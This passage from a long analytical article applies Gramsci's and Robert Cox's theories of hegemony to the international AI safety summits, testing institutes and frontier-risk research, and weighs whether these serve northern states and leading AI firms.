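# Frontier AI risk governance as a northern hegemonic project: neo-Gramscian and critical theory accounts

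## The AI summits and the claim that they serve a northern project

Frontier AI risk governance consists of the summits, declarations, company commitments, testing institutes and expert reports through which governments and AI firms have responded since 2023 to severe risks from the most capable AI models. Its main events have been four international summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The host governments describe these meetings as cooperation on dangers and benefits that everyone shares. A critical tradition in the study of international relations suggests instead that the summits serve rich northern states, the few firms that build the leading models and experts close to both, and that other countries go along because the organisers present those interests as humanity's own.

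That tradition goes back to Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote his most important work in Mussolini's prisons, and to Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who applied Gramsci's ideas to world politics in the early 1980s. Scholars who follow Cox are called neo-Gramscians. They use "hegemony" to mean leadership that rests mainly on consent, with coercion in reserve, so a state can be far stronger than its rivals without being hegemonic. The hegemony thesis is the claim that summit-based governance of frontier risk is a hegemonic project of northern states, frontier firms and aligned experts. "Northern" refers to the Global North, a loose political label for the richer, historically dominant states. The other states make up the Global South, and people disagree about whether China belongs there.

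### Frontier AI and its risks

The first summit's agreed text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), applies the word "frontier" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition is relative, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and the firms the term covers are always the ones in the lead. These firms are few, and investors value them very highly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a work of critical political economy, puts the American developer Anthropic's valuation at US$61.5 billion in March 2025 and about US$965 billion by mid-2026.

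Two kinds of severe risk dominate the discussion. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions and they fail to correct it. The governments at Bletchley said these models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

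The declaration's signatories also listed more everyday harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, and called action on them urgent. But the programme of work near the end of the declaration concerns frontier risk. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of it and develop national policies in response, with better evaluations and safety testing. Critics emphasise this imbalance.

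### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed its declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. In its press release, the UK government (2023) referred to "Leading AI nations", a phrase that fits the United States and China better than Kenya, Rwanda or Chile, which also backed the declaration.

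South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and it produced two main texts. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), names the ten: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All are rich and nearly all are American allies. In the declaration, as the UK government published it, they called for cooperation on AI that would "protect and promote democratic values", wording that China would be unlikely to sign.

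The ministerial group was wider, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda among its parties. It does not name Brazil or China, which had both backed the Bletchley text. China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement, according to the news service MLex in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers' main promise was to work on the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would count as a severe risk. The leading example in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was help with building biological or chemical weapons. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, also signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising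 to publish their own plans for managing such risks.

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-organiser. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the final statement on the day. China signed, but Britain and the United States, which had a new administration, did not. The focus had also changed, with the signatories calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, setting up an observatory for its energy use, and warning against "market concentration". That warning is hard to reconcile with the view that the summits have consistently served the leading firms, although the statement obliged nobody to act on it.

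India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South. Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, when the text came out on 21 February 2026. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) gave a total of 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, and the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) uses the same figure. A copy of the declaration on an Indian embassy's website (AI Impact Summit, 2026) reflects a stage between these two counts. It lists 87 countries, including Bangladesh, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Adding Costa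 Rica and Guatemala brings the total to 89 countries and two organisations. Nigeria and Türkiye, which supported the Bletchley text, are not among the endorsers.

The New Delhi declaration is entirely voluntary. In it, countries addressed seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills and energy efficiency, and mostly "took note" of optional charters and platforms. A short passage on security includes a favourable mention of industry-led measures. The terms "frontier", "misuse" and "loss of control" do not appear. Fortune reported that many had hoped the summit would show middle powers how to keep the benefits of AI from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies, and that some of those who wanted a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

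The number of endorsing countries tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while frontier risk almost disappeared from the main text. The label "frontier-risk summit" fits Bletchley and Seoul well, Paris poorly and New Delhi hardly at all. The total number of signatures from all four meetings is therefore not a reliable measure of consent to frontier-risk governance.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with a yearly conference of the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", so safety returns as half of the programme. The Swiss Federal Council also promises, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that sponsors'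 money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes, which suggests that the organisers expected questions about sponsors' influence. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

### The testing institutes and the expert report

Two products of Bletchley have continued outside the summits. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their safety, and a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning.

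Other governments also founded institutes, and in Seoul the ten leaders and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income economy. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no power over companies. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

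Bengio's project became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well the known safeguards work, and leaves policy to governments. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) nominated members of the panel that advised on the first full edition.

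To a supporter of the hegemony thesis, the institutes and the report bring experts into the alliance. An obvious answer is that public testing makes a government less dependent on the firms, because a government that cannot test models has to take the firms' word for what the models can do.

### The thesis in four claims

The hegemony thesis consists of four claims. This division is a reconstruction from Gramsci and Cox, and most critics of the summits argue for only one or two of the claims.

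1. A bloc exists. Northern states, frontier firms and safety experts form a lasting alliance, which rests on common ideas as well as common interests.
2. The bloc sets the agenda. Its members largely decide which AI problems come before governments and in what terms, and they have put catastrophic risk ahead of matters such as working conditions or unequal access.
3. The rules favour the bloc's members. Thresholds, tests and commitments leave the leading firms and states better placed than their rivals, whether or not anyone planned it.
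4. Others consent because the project looks universal. Southern governments sign without anyone forcing them, since the talk of humanity and shared risk makes the arrangement appear to be in everybody's interest.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Rules that favour the leading firms could result from lobbying, with no lasting bloc behind them. An alliance could also control the agenda and then write rules that place heavy burdens on its own members. The claim about consent separates the hegemony thesis from familiar complaints about lobbyists or great powers, and it is also the hardest to establish. The support of eighty-nine countries for the New Delhi text is consistent with the thesis, but equally consistent with the view that the interests at stake really are common, or with the possibility that the text requires so little that signing is less trouble than refusing.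 Choosing between these explanations requires evidence that a list of signatories doesn't provide, namely why particular governments signed, what they had asked for and what they gave up to get it.

The thesis can hold even if experts sincerely fear a catastrophe and the dangers are real. Firms may still profit from that fear, and the arrangements against the dangers may still be lopsided. Proof that a model had helped with a serious attack would therefore not refute the thesis. At the same time, a safety rule may be necessary even if OpenAI or Google gained from it.

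### Who holds it

Hardly anyone defends all four claims in Gramsci's or Cox's terms. Few writers have applied Gramsci to AI, and most of those who have don't focus on the summits. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, argued that large language models are conservative by nature, because they encode the "historic bloc" that made them (Gramsci's name for a lasting fit between economic power, institutions and ideas) in a form that even billionaires with an ideological purpose find difficult to change. He writes about culture, and the remedy he considers is a different kind of model, built around other values. Gilman, in *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals*, applies Gramsci's idea of organic intellectuals, thinkers who give a social group its understanding of itself, to the ideologues of the technology industry. Aliran's commentary *Why Gramsci still matters for Malaysia's AI governance*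 is about how unequal arrangements come to look normal inside one country.

The academic literature is thin as well. *AI gemony* (2025), an article in *AI and Ethics*, adapts the concept of hegemony to AI but concludes that this form of dominance is unstable and does not automatically favour the ruling elite, which is awkward for the thesis. *Algorithmic Power and the Dialectics of Humanity* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses Gramsci alongside Marx, the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon and the economic historian Karl Polanyi to criticise AI under capitalism. A few other recent articles give neo-Gramscian accounts of generative AI and the platform economy. No known journal article from 2025 or 2026 focuses on the summits and argues the whole thesis with Gramsci's or Cox's concepts, so the full thesis is closer to a possible position than to an established school of thought.

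Critics who don't draw on Gramsci have more to say about actual policy. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema, points out that President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but reserved its strongest obligations for large models and for future systems above certain thresholds of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is evidence of US priorities at the time of the Bletchley summit but little evidence of them since. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, argues that once people accept a scenario of human extinction, every other problem looks small beside it and funding follows. The group cites OpenAI's grants for research on the safety of superhuman systems. Both arguments concern who sets the agenda, but neither shows that a lasting bloc exists.

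*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) uses international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape one another, to explain why governments have developed and enforced AI rules so unevenly. States often have reasons to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. This supports part of the claim about a bloc. But Reis also argues that some AI workers are geopolitical actors too, and if employees can act against their employers, frontier firms are less dependable members of any alliance than the thesis assumes.

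Outright rejections of the claim are scarce, probably because so few people have put the full thesis to the summits' supporters, who have defended the summits on other grounds. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* grants that Bletchley prioritised long-term risks and caused controversy, but still judges it a substantive contribution to global governance. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) defends the summit by comparing AI with the internet, whose designers gave no thought to security and held no similar early meeting. It also acknowledges that hosting the summit brought Britain considerable advantages. A neo-Gramscian could cite this, but an advantage for Britain is compatible with a benefit for everyone else, and the thesis needs evidence that the two diverged.

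Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, asks how authoritarian ideas cross borders and affect the way other countries govern AI. His main case is the notion of "AI sovereignty". He is not responding to the hegemony thesis, but if he is right, the North has competitors in exporting ideas about AI, and a southern government that demands sovereignty over the technology may be repeating an authoritarian state's argument while appearing to resist a northern one.

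## Hegemony: rule by consent in Gramsci and Cox

Hegemony in Gramsci's and Cox's sense depends on consent, which a leading group wins partly by making concessions. Cox's test for consent, which Budd (2007) quotes in *Gramsci's Marxism and international relations*, is whether "the weak accept the prevailing power relations as legitimate". Obeying only because resistance looks hopeless would not count as consent.

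### Why capitalism survived in western Europe

Communists took power in Russia in 1917, but the revolutions they expected in western Europe failed or never came, although capitalism was older there and the working class larger. Gramsci, a former leader of the Italian Communist Party, tried to explain this in his prison notebooks of 1929 to 1935. The notebooks are fragmentary, and readers still disagree about them. The most influential reading for world politics is Cox (1983), *Gramsci, hegemony, and international relations*, which a Spanish journal republished as Cox (2016), *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales*. Cox wanted ideas he could use, and said he was not writing a critical study of Gramsci.

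On Cox's account, Gramsci found the answer in civil society, meaning the churches, schools, newspapers and associations outside government in the narrow sense. The tsarist state was formidable but had little civil society behind it, so a small, disciplined party could take the country by seizing the state. In Britain, France, Germany or Italy, a party that captured the ministries would still have faced many institutions that taught people to expect roughly what the existing order offered. Gramsci compared the western state to an outer ditch and these institutions to fortresses behind it, and he counted them as part of the state in a wider sense. One of his examples was Italy's Masonic lodges, which linked the officials who ran the new state after unification.

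Where capitalism was oldest, the owners of industry also had to make concessions to workers and small proprietors in order to lead them. Some of these concessions eventually led to social democracy, and capitalism lasted because it had become more bearable. The owners' position was so secure that they often left government to others, such as the landed aristocracy in England or the Junkers, the landowning nobles of Prussia.

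Hegemony still involves force. Gramsci borrowed Machiavelli's image of power as a centaur, half man and half beast. Cox took him to mean that hegemony prevails as long as consent is foremost, with coercion available but rarely needed. Budd thinks this reading is too neat. Gramsci defined hegemony in one place as a combination of force and consent, and elsewhere only as intellectual and moral leadership. He also described workers as holding two outlooks at once, a conformist one absorbed from society and a critical one learned from experience. Such a worker may accept the order in general and still fight it at work, so the absence of revolt is poor evidence of consent.

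Gramsci distinguished three levels at which a group can understand its interests. At the lowest, members of a single trade recognise a shared interest, as when steelmakers want a tariff on steel. At the next, employers as a class recognise a common economic interest. At the hegemonic level, the leading class combines its interests with those of the classes below it and presents these combined interests as universal. The institutions built on that basis do not appear to belong to any one class, and they give subordinate groups some real satisfaction without undermining the leading class's leadership or vital interests. A concession that sacrificed one of those vital interests would therefore be evidence against hegemony.

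Gramsci therefore distinguished two revolutionary strategies. In a "war of movement", revolutionaries attack the state directly, as the Bolsheviks did. Where civil society is strong, this attack fails even if they briefly take the government buildings. The alternative there is a "war of position", in which they slowly build rival institutions, rival ideas and an alliance of subordinate groups inside the existing society. They have to resist the temptation to settle for the improvements that are always available within the existing order.

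### Passive revolution and trasformismo

Some countries never had a hegemonic class. Italy imported parts of a social order that revolutions elsewhere had created, without removing its old rulers. Northern industrialists could not lead the whole peninsula, so they allied with southern landowners, and most Italians had no lasting part in unification. Gramsci called this kind of change passive revolution, because it came from above and from abroad without a popular upheaval.

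*Trasformismo*, or co-optation, was a typical technique of passive revolution. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian politics before the First World War, tried to bring northern industrial workers into a common front with their employers by offering both tariff protection. Leaders who might have organised an opposition joined the governing coalition instead. Politicians can also co-opt ideas, by adopting a dangerous one and adjusting it to fit existing policy.

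Scholars use "passive revolution" in two incompatible ways. Cox treated it as the counterpart of hegemony, the condition of a society in which no dominant class has achieved hegemony. But Okereke (2015), in *Neo-Gramscianism and Climate Governance*, describes it as a way for a hegemonic alliance to keep its position by conceding secondary matters to protect the essentials. Rinaldi and Pires (2021), in *International Organizations and Change in World Orders in Coxian Critical Theory*, consider the second reading more faithful to Gramsci, and add that the term "counter-hegemony" does not occur in his work. The two definitions lead to different interpretations when a southern government copies a northern institution with no domestic movement behind it. On Cox's definition, hegemony is weak in that country, while on Okereke's, the copying may be a sign of hegemony.

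### Cox's triad

Cox worked at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, from 1947 to 1972, and he turned to Gramsci to understand what such bodies do. *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (Cox, 1981) offers a framework in which three kinds of force combine, in any period, into a "historical structure" that limits what people can do without dictating it. The article also distinguishes theory that takes the existing order as given from theory that examines how that order arose.

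Sinclair (2016), in *Robert W. Cox's Method of Historical Structures Redux*, sets out the three elements of Cox's method. Material capabilities are technologies, factories and natural resources, including the means of destruction. Ideas include notions that nearly everyone shares, such as diplomatic immunity, and different groups' rival views of a good social order. Institutions stabilise an arrangement, but they can also develop independently of it or become a site of conflict. No element determines the others by definition, and *Robert W. Cox and Critical Theory of International Relations* stresses that change can begin with any of them. Cox applied the three elements at three levels: the social groups created by the organisation of production, forms of state, and world orders.

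For Cox, hegemony at the world level is a fit between material capabilities, ideas and institutions. Cox did not apply this to AI himself, but in a reconstruction the capabilities would be chips, data centres and models, the leading idea would be a danger common to all humanity, and the institutions would be the summits and testing institutes. Sinclair's main complaint is that Cox made the structure visible but did not make clear how and why things change. A researcher could therefore show that the chips, the idea and the summits fit together and still not know whether anyone had arranged the fit or what would end it.

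Cox also argued that to become hegemonic, a state must found and protect an order that is universal in conception and that most other states within its reach find compatible with their interests. An order in which one state directly exploits the rest would not qualify. Agreement between governments is not enough either, because a world hegemony also connects social classes across borders through a shared way of producing goods. It begins when the leading class of a powerful country extends its national hegemony abroad, and other countries copy its economic institutions, technology and culture. Poorer countries on the edge of the world economy, which Cox called the periphery, copy these without undergoing the social changes that produced them, so he expected hegemony to be full of contradictions there, though firm at the centre.

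By these standards Cox counted two hegemonic periods in modern history. Between about 1845 and 1875 Britain led a world economy under doctrines, such as free trade and the gold standard, that suited British supremacy but sounded universal. From about 1945 to 1965 the United States led a similar order. Cox called the years between these periods non-hegemonic, a time of rival powers, protectionism and two world wars. He thought the American order no longer worked well after the mid-1960s, and saw three possible successors: a rebuilt hegemony with more political management, a world split into economic spheres around the great powers, or a counter-hegemony based in the Third World. He called his dates provisional, but a follower of Cox who accepts them cannot simply assume that the AI summits express an existing American hegemony. The hegemony thesis is easier to defend as a claim about an attempt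 to build or rebuild one.

### Five marks of an organisation that serves hegemony

International organisations interested Cox because a hegemonic order develops its institutions and its ideology through them. He listed five features that reveal this role, which Rinaldi and Pires reproduce in English:

1. The organisation's rules help the hegemonic order to expand.
2. The organisation is itself a product of that order.
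3. It gives the order's norms ideological legitimacy.
4. It co-opts elites from peripheral countries.
5. It absorbs ideas that oppose the order.

Cox illustrated them mainly with the postwar economic institutions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank came out of a 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. Their rules promoted a liberal world economy, in which cross-border trade and eventually capital flows could grow. The rules also allowed exceptions for countries in difficulty and left governments more room to deal with unemployment than the gold standard had, provided national policies stayed consistent with the liberal goal. As a result, the order expanded, and those who might have lost from it could adjust with tolerable hardship.

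The second mark is that, in Cox's account, the hegemonic state usually starts such institutions and must at least support them. It first consults a few second-rank powers and secures their backing. Bretton Woods fits well, because American and British officials had done most of the drafting before the other delegations arrived. Voting in the IMF and the World Bank also favours the dominant powers. Most other large organisations give each state one vote, but Cox thought that informal influence in them still follows economic and political strength. This mark proves little on its own, because almost any organisation is a product of the order in which governments create it. But if a hegemonic institution needs at least the leading state's support, the American refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 counts against the hegemony thesis, at least for that summit.

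Cox's examples of legitimation were the OECD and the ILO, his former employer. When the OECD recommended monetarism, the doctrine that governments should fight inflation by controlling the money supply, it endorsed what policymakers in the core countries already believed. It also strengthened officials who cared most about inflation against colleagues who worried about jobs. The ILO promoted bargaining between governments, employers and unions as a general model, though the arrangement had developed in the core countries. However, governments adopted monetarism mostly in the 1970s, after what Cox called the hegemonic period had ended. An organisation can evidently show the five marks when the wider order is no longer hegemonic, so finding all five at the AI summits would not establish that a world hegemony exists.

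Talented people from poorer countries often join international organisations hoping to change them from within. Cox thought they could at most carry home pieces of "modernisation" that local power-holders can live with. He compared hegemony to a pillow, which absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to rest on. In his view, participation would threaten hegemony only if the participants spoke for an organised social and political challenge at home.

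Cox's example of an absorbed idea is self-reliance. The term originally meant development that a country would direct for itself, as a challenge to the world economy. International agencies then adopted it for do-it-yourself welfare programmes meant to help rural people support themselves and stay out of the cities. Used this way, self-reliance made the existing economy more stable. The example works because Cox could say what the term originally meant and which part of that meaning the agencies had dropped. Without such a comparison, the last two marks are too easy to find. A critic could call any southern official co-opted and any accepted proposal absorbed, and nothing the organisation did would count as a real change.

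Budd's objection to Cox's whole case is that it greatly underrates force. In Budd's view, the central fact of the years after 1945 was the armed rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and western Europe followed Washington largely because American weapons protected it. Budd also credits rearmament with much of the long economic boom that kept the allies content, though not always. European governments forced the Americans to moderate their free-trade plans in the late 1940s, and quarrels multiplied after 1960. These quarrels are weak evidence against Cox, since a hegemonic state is supposed to give ground on secondary matters. The point about protection is much stronger, because Cox held that an order is less hegemonic the more it needs military force. By that rule the American order looks less consensual than he claimed, although giving Europeans protection they wanted is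 hardly coercion.

Rinaldi and Pires show that in some of his writings Cox saw international organisations not only as instruments of the powerful but also as places where new ideas about world order could develop. His example was the UN of the 1970s, where Third World governments put forward a New International Economic Order. He was less hopeful in his 1983 essay, where he argued that radicals would gain little even if they took control of such bodies, because the bodies have no adequate popular base, and that change has to begin inside countries.

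### Dominance and hegemonic stability

Much writing on international relations uses "hegemony" to mean the control of some countries by others, which Cox preferred to call dominance. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council gives Nazi Germany as an extreme case. It offered the peoples it conquered no broader justification for its rule, so beyond its borders it could rely only on coercion and a handful of collaborators, and resistance tied down its forces. Napoleon could recruit German, Polish and Dutch troops for his march on Moscow because he brought an ideology of modern administration as well as an army. In AI, a state that cut off another's supply of chips would be exercising dominance. It would be closer to hegemony if the other state's officials came to regard the supplier's safety standards as simply good practice.

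Hegemonic stability theory defines a hegemon as the strongest state, which one can identify by measuring its resources. The theory came into the study of world politics from international economics, and Worth (2010), in *Recasting Gramsci in international politics*, traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman. Its supporters argue that an open and stable world economy needs one dominant state that is able and willing to supply shared benefits, such as a sound currency and open markets. Other states may cooperate out of self-interest, and what they believe about the order matters little. Cox agreed that the leading state supplies things others want, but he also asked which groups inside each country gain and how the arrangement came to seem natural. Stability theorists expect trouble when the strongest state weakens, whereas in Cox's view an order can lose its hegemony while its leader remains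 the strongest, if others stop believing in it.

A hegemonic state can lose some arguments and remain hegemonic. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes hegemony as the ability to set the basic direction and overall agenda. That is true to Cox, but it makes the concept hard to test, since a defender can always class a defeat as minor. Gramsci's limit is a useful check. A researcher should say in advance which interests are vital to the leading group, and then see whether the group ever gives one up.

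### The nearest model: business and the environment

Cox wrote about whole world orders. The closest precedent for studying a single policy field in which a few firms hold much of the expertise is David Levy and Peter Newell's work on the environment. In *Business Strategy and International Environmental Governance*, Levy and Newell (2002) explained the patchwork of international environmental rules as the outcome of bargaining, compromise and alliances among states, companies and other groups. Their edited book (Levy and Newell, 2004) contains case studies of climate change, the ozone layer, tropical logging and the ISO 14000 standards for environmental management.

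Their approach, as Okereke describes it, usefully revises Cox's. A firm's influence depends on its money and technology, but also on how it organises, which alliances it makes and how it describes the problem. A group with fewer resources but better tactics can therefore sometimes outmanoeuvre a richer one, though existing economic structures limit the possible outcomes. David Levy and Daniel Egan's *A neo-Gramscian approach to corporate political strategy* (2003) applied the same ideas to companies in the climate negotiations. It concluded that a firm's market strategy and political strategy are hard to separate, because a company defends its technology and its public legitimacy at the same time.

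Okereke also reports a study by Stephan, who interpreted the EU's emissions trading system as a passive revolution in which governments and business adopted a market in pollution permits to neutralise the more radical idea of a carbon tax. This method explains why industry preferred permits to a tax, but it risks overlooking simpler reasons for the result. EU tax measures need the agreement of every member state, and emissions trading did not. Bernstein, another scholar of environmental politics whom Okereke discusses, argues that neo-Gramscians are good at identifying the interests behind a policy but worse at showing how those interests became legitimate. He also thinks they neglect values and norms. Okereke replies that economic interests have mattered more than such critics admit, though he accepts the point about moral values.

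None of this literature is about frontier AI, so applying it there is a reconstruction. Applying it would lead a researcher to ask what AI firms have that governments need, who the firms' allies are, and whose description of the risks officials adopted. It would also mean treating the firms as rivals with different strategies, which the phrase "the leading firms" tends to hide. AI differs greatly from the climate case because fossil-fuel companies had reason to play down climate change, while the heads of several leading AI firms have warned of catastrophe. The closer parallel may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on gases that damage the ozone layer. According to Levy's *U.S. Business Strategies and Climate Change*, the technology strategies of leading chemical companies helped shape the treaty's content and timetable. The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering, so the industry's influence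 did not defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Can Gramsci's concepts leave the nation-state?

Gramsci devised his concepts for countries whose government, territory and civil society had developed together. The world has no government, and it is doubtful whether it has a civil society. Randall Germain and Michael Kenny raised this problem in *Engaging Gramsci* (1998), the best-known critique of the neo-Gramscians. In Gramsci, the state and civil society support and define each other, so it is unclear what a global civil society could be without a global state, or what a world hegemony would be exercised over. Okereke cites a similar doubt from Paul Wapner, who sees civil society as a product of particular western histories.

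Cox partly anticipated the objection that hegemony requires a state. In his account, world hegemony grows out of a national hegemony, and he never claimed that it needs a world state. International organisations rest on the leading classes of the core countries and, through them, on a wider public there. He still regarded the nation as the only place where a new historic bloc could form. But if the popular base of world hegemony lies in the core, then what reaches the periphery is mostly agreement among elites, which is much less than Gramsci meant by consent.

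Others reply that Gramsci was less national than the objection supposes. Levy and Newell point out that he saw capitalism and class consciousness crossing borders. Budd, though critical of Cox, finds the same international outlook in Gramsci's idea of passive revolution, which explains change in one country by developments in others. Amusquivar (2021), in *Sobre o "internacional" em Gramsci*, disputes Cox's premise that Gramsci had little to say about international relations. Wapner himself accepts that "global civil society" is a useful term wherever people have the same kind of space and ties across borders as they do within a country. Okereke adds that many scholars now apply Gramsci to world politics without trouble, though this shows only that the practice is popular.

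Worth accepts much of the criticism but blames Cox's dominance over the field, not Gramsci. He argues that neo-Gramscian case studies mostly describe how elites build a project from the top, but give little attention to the culture and everyday practices through which subordinate groups come to accept it. He wants a more open theory that draws on Gramscians from outside international relations, such as Stuart Hall, who studied the popular appeal of Thatcherism in Britain.

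Worth's reply is the most demanding for the hegemony thesis, because it implies that the summits are poor evidence of consent. Ministers who endorse a declaration may speak for almost nobody on AI. A researcher would have to study newspapers, universities, unions and technology companies in Kenya or India, and ask what these groups wanted from AI before the summits began, to find out whether people there accept the leadership of northern states and frontier firms.

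## "Theory is always for someone": whose interests frontier-risk research serves

If the AI summits have a leading idea in Cox's sense, it is that of a danger common to all humanity. Researchers had been writing about that danger for some two decades before governments took it up at Bletchley, so anyone who thinks the summits serve particular interests has to ask whose interests the research serves. Cox wrote in his 1981 article that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose", reputedly the most quoted line in international relations theory, according to *Traditional, Problem-Solving and Critical Theory* (2016). The German philosopher Max Horkheimer had made much the same point in the 1930s, when he wrote that no theory of society is free of political motives.

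### What Cox meant

Cox thought that people theorise from a position in society and history. A scholar's nation and class, and whether their country is gaining or losing power, affect which problems seem urgent. The more sophisticated a theory is, the more it reflects on its starting point and gets beyond it, although the starting point always leaves a trace. Cox distrusted theories that claim to have no standpoint, and recommended examining them as ideology.

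A theory that serves a purpose can still be true. Actuaries estimate life expectancy for insurers who want to make money, and their tables can be accurate. Cox's sentence is a reason to ask why someone studied one question and not another, but it doesn't help us decide whether the answer is right.

The word "for" is also ambiguous. A theory may be for the people whose outlook its author shares, for those the author intends to help, or for those who actually benefit. A safety researcher who wants to protect everyone might still benefit AI companies' shareholders most, by making the companies' products more reliable. Cox accepted that theorists can sustain an existing order without meaning to. But an argument from who the researchers are to who gains from their work needs a step connecting the two.

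Cox distinguished two kinds of theory by their purpose. Problem-solving theorists accept the world as it is, including who holds power, and deal with particular troubles so that existing institutions work smoothly. They divide the world into specialised areas and assume that everything outside their own area will stay constant, which lets them study a few variables closely and reach precise results. Critical theorists ask how the existing order arose and whether it is changing. They also start from a single issue, but build up a picture of the larger whole it belongs to. In AI, a problem-solving researcher might look for ways to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, while a critical theorist would ask why a few companies get to decide whether such a model exists.

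Cox saw weaknesses in both problem-solving and critical theory. Problem-solving theory is precise because it assumes a fixed order, but no social order is fixed for long. He called its purpose conservative and denied that it was value-free, because anyone who takes an order as given has in practice accepted it. Critical theory takes a wider view, but its concepts are vaguer and theorists have to keep adjusting them. Critical theorists may prefer a different order, but only one that could feasibly develop out of the present one. Cox wanted them to reject improbable alternatives as firmly as they reject the idea that the present order is permanent.

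E-International Relations' *IR Theory*, an essay on problem-solving and critical theory, notes that Cox considered both practical and traced the strength of problem-solving theory to the procedures that define it. The essay therefore disputes the assumption, which readers often make, that he ranked critical theory higher. On this reading, calling frontier-risk research problem-solving theory is not in itself a criticism. Whether it becomes one depends on what the research leaves out.

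### The argument in premises

The following argument is a reconstruction that applies Cox's ideas to frontier risk. The critics who come closest to making it each support only part of it.

1. All theory has a standpoint.
2. Frontier-risk research grew up in northern universities, firms and philanthropies.
3. It takes the present ownership and pace of AI development as given.
4. Therefore it serves those who gain from that order.

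The first premise is the hardest to dispute, but it adds the least to the argument because it is as true of climate science as of AI safety. Cox was also writing mainly about social and political theory, whereas frontier-risk research combines such theory with technical measurement. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network should give the same result in Nairobi as in London. But deciding to test for that ability, and to call a high score a severe risk, involves judgements about society on which people in the two cities might differ. The premise is therefore a stronger criticism of the field's concepts than of its measurements.

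One of those concepts, existential risk, does reflect a clear standpoint. In an influential 2002 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include anything that would stop humanity from reaching technological maturity or spreading beyond Earth. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that this puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a distant future in which people live sustainably and fairly but without major technological progress. Few people who don't already value technological expansion would call the second a catastrophe. But the declaration governments made at Bletchley does not depend on this definition. It concerns serious harm from the capabilities of particular models, which people can worry about without having any view on settling other planets.

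### Who speaks for humanity

The second premise is broadly right about the field's origins. Grba describes how existential-risk studies gained institutions, public attention and money from the technology sector in the first two decades of this century, though he grants that the field is not monolithic. These origins may explain why its researchers tend to speak for humanity as a whole, but they don't show whether funding and careers bind those researchers to governments and firms in a lasting alliance.

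Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examined that habit. They were responding to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who had proposed a policy of "existential security" that would protect humankind as national security protects the nation. Sears relied on securitisation theory, which explains how leaders justify exceptional measures by describing something as a threat to the survival of a valued object.

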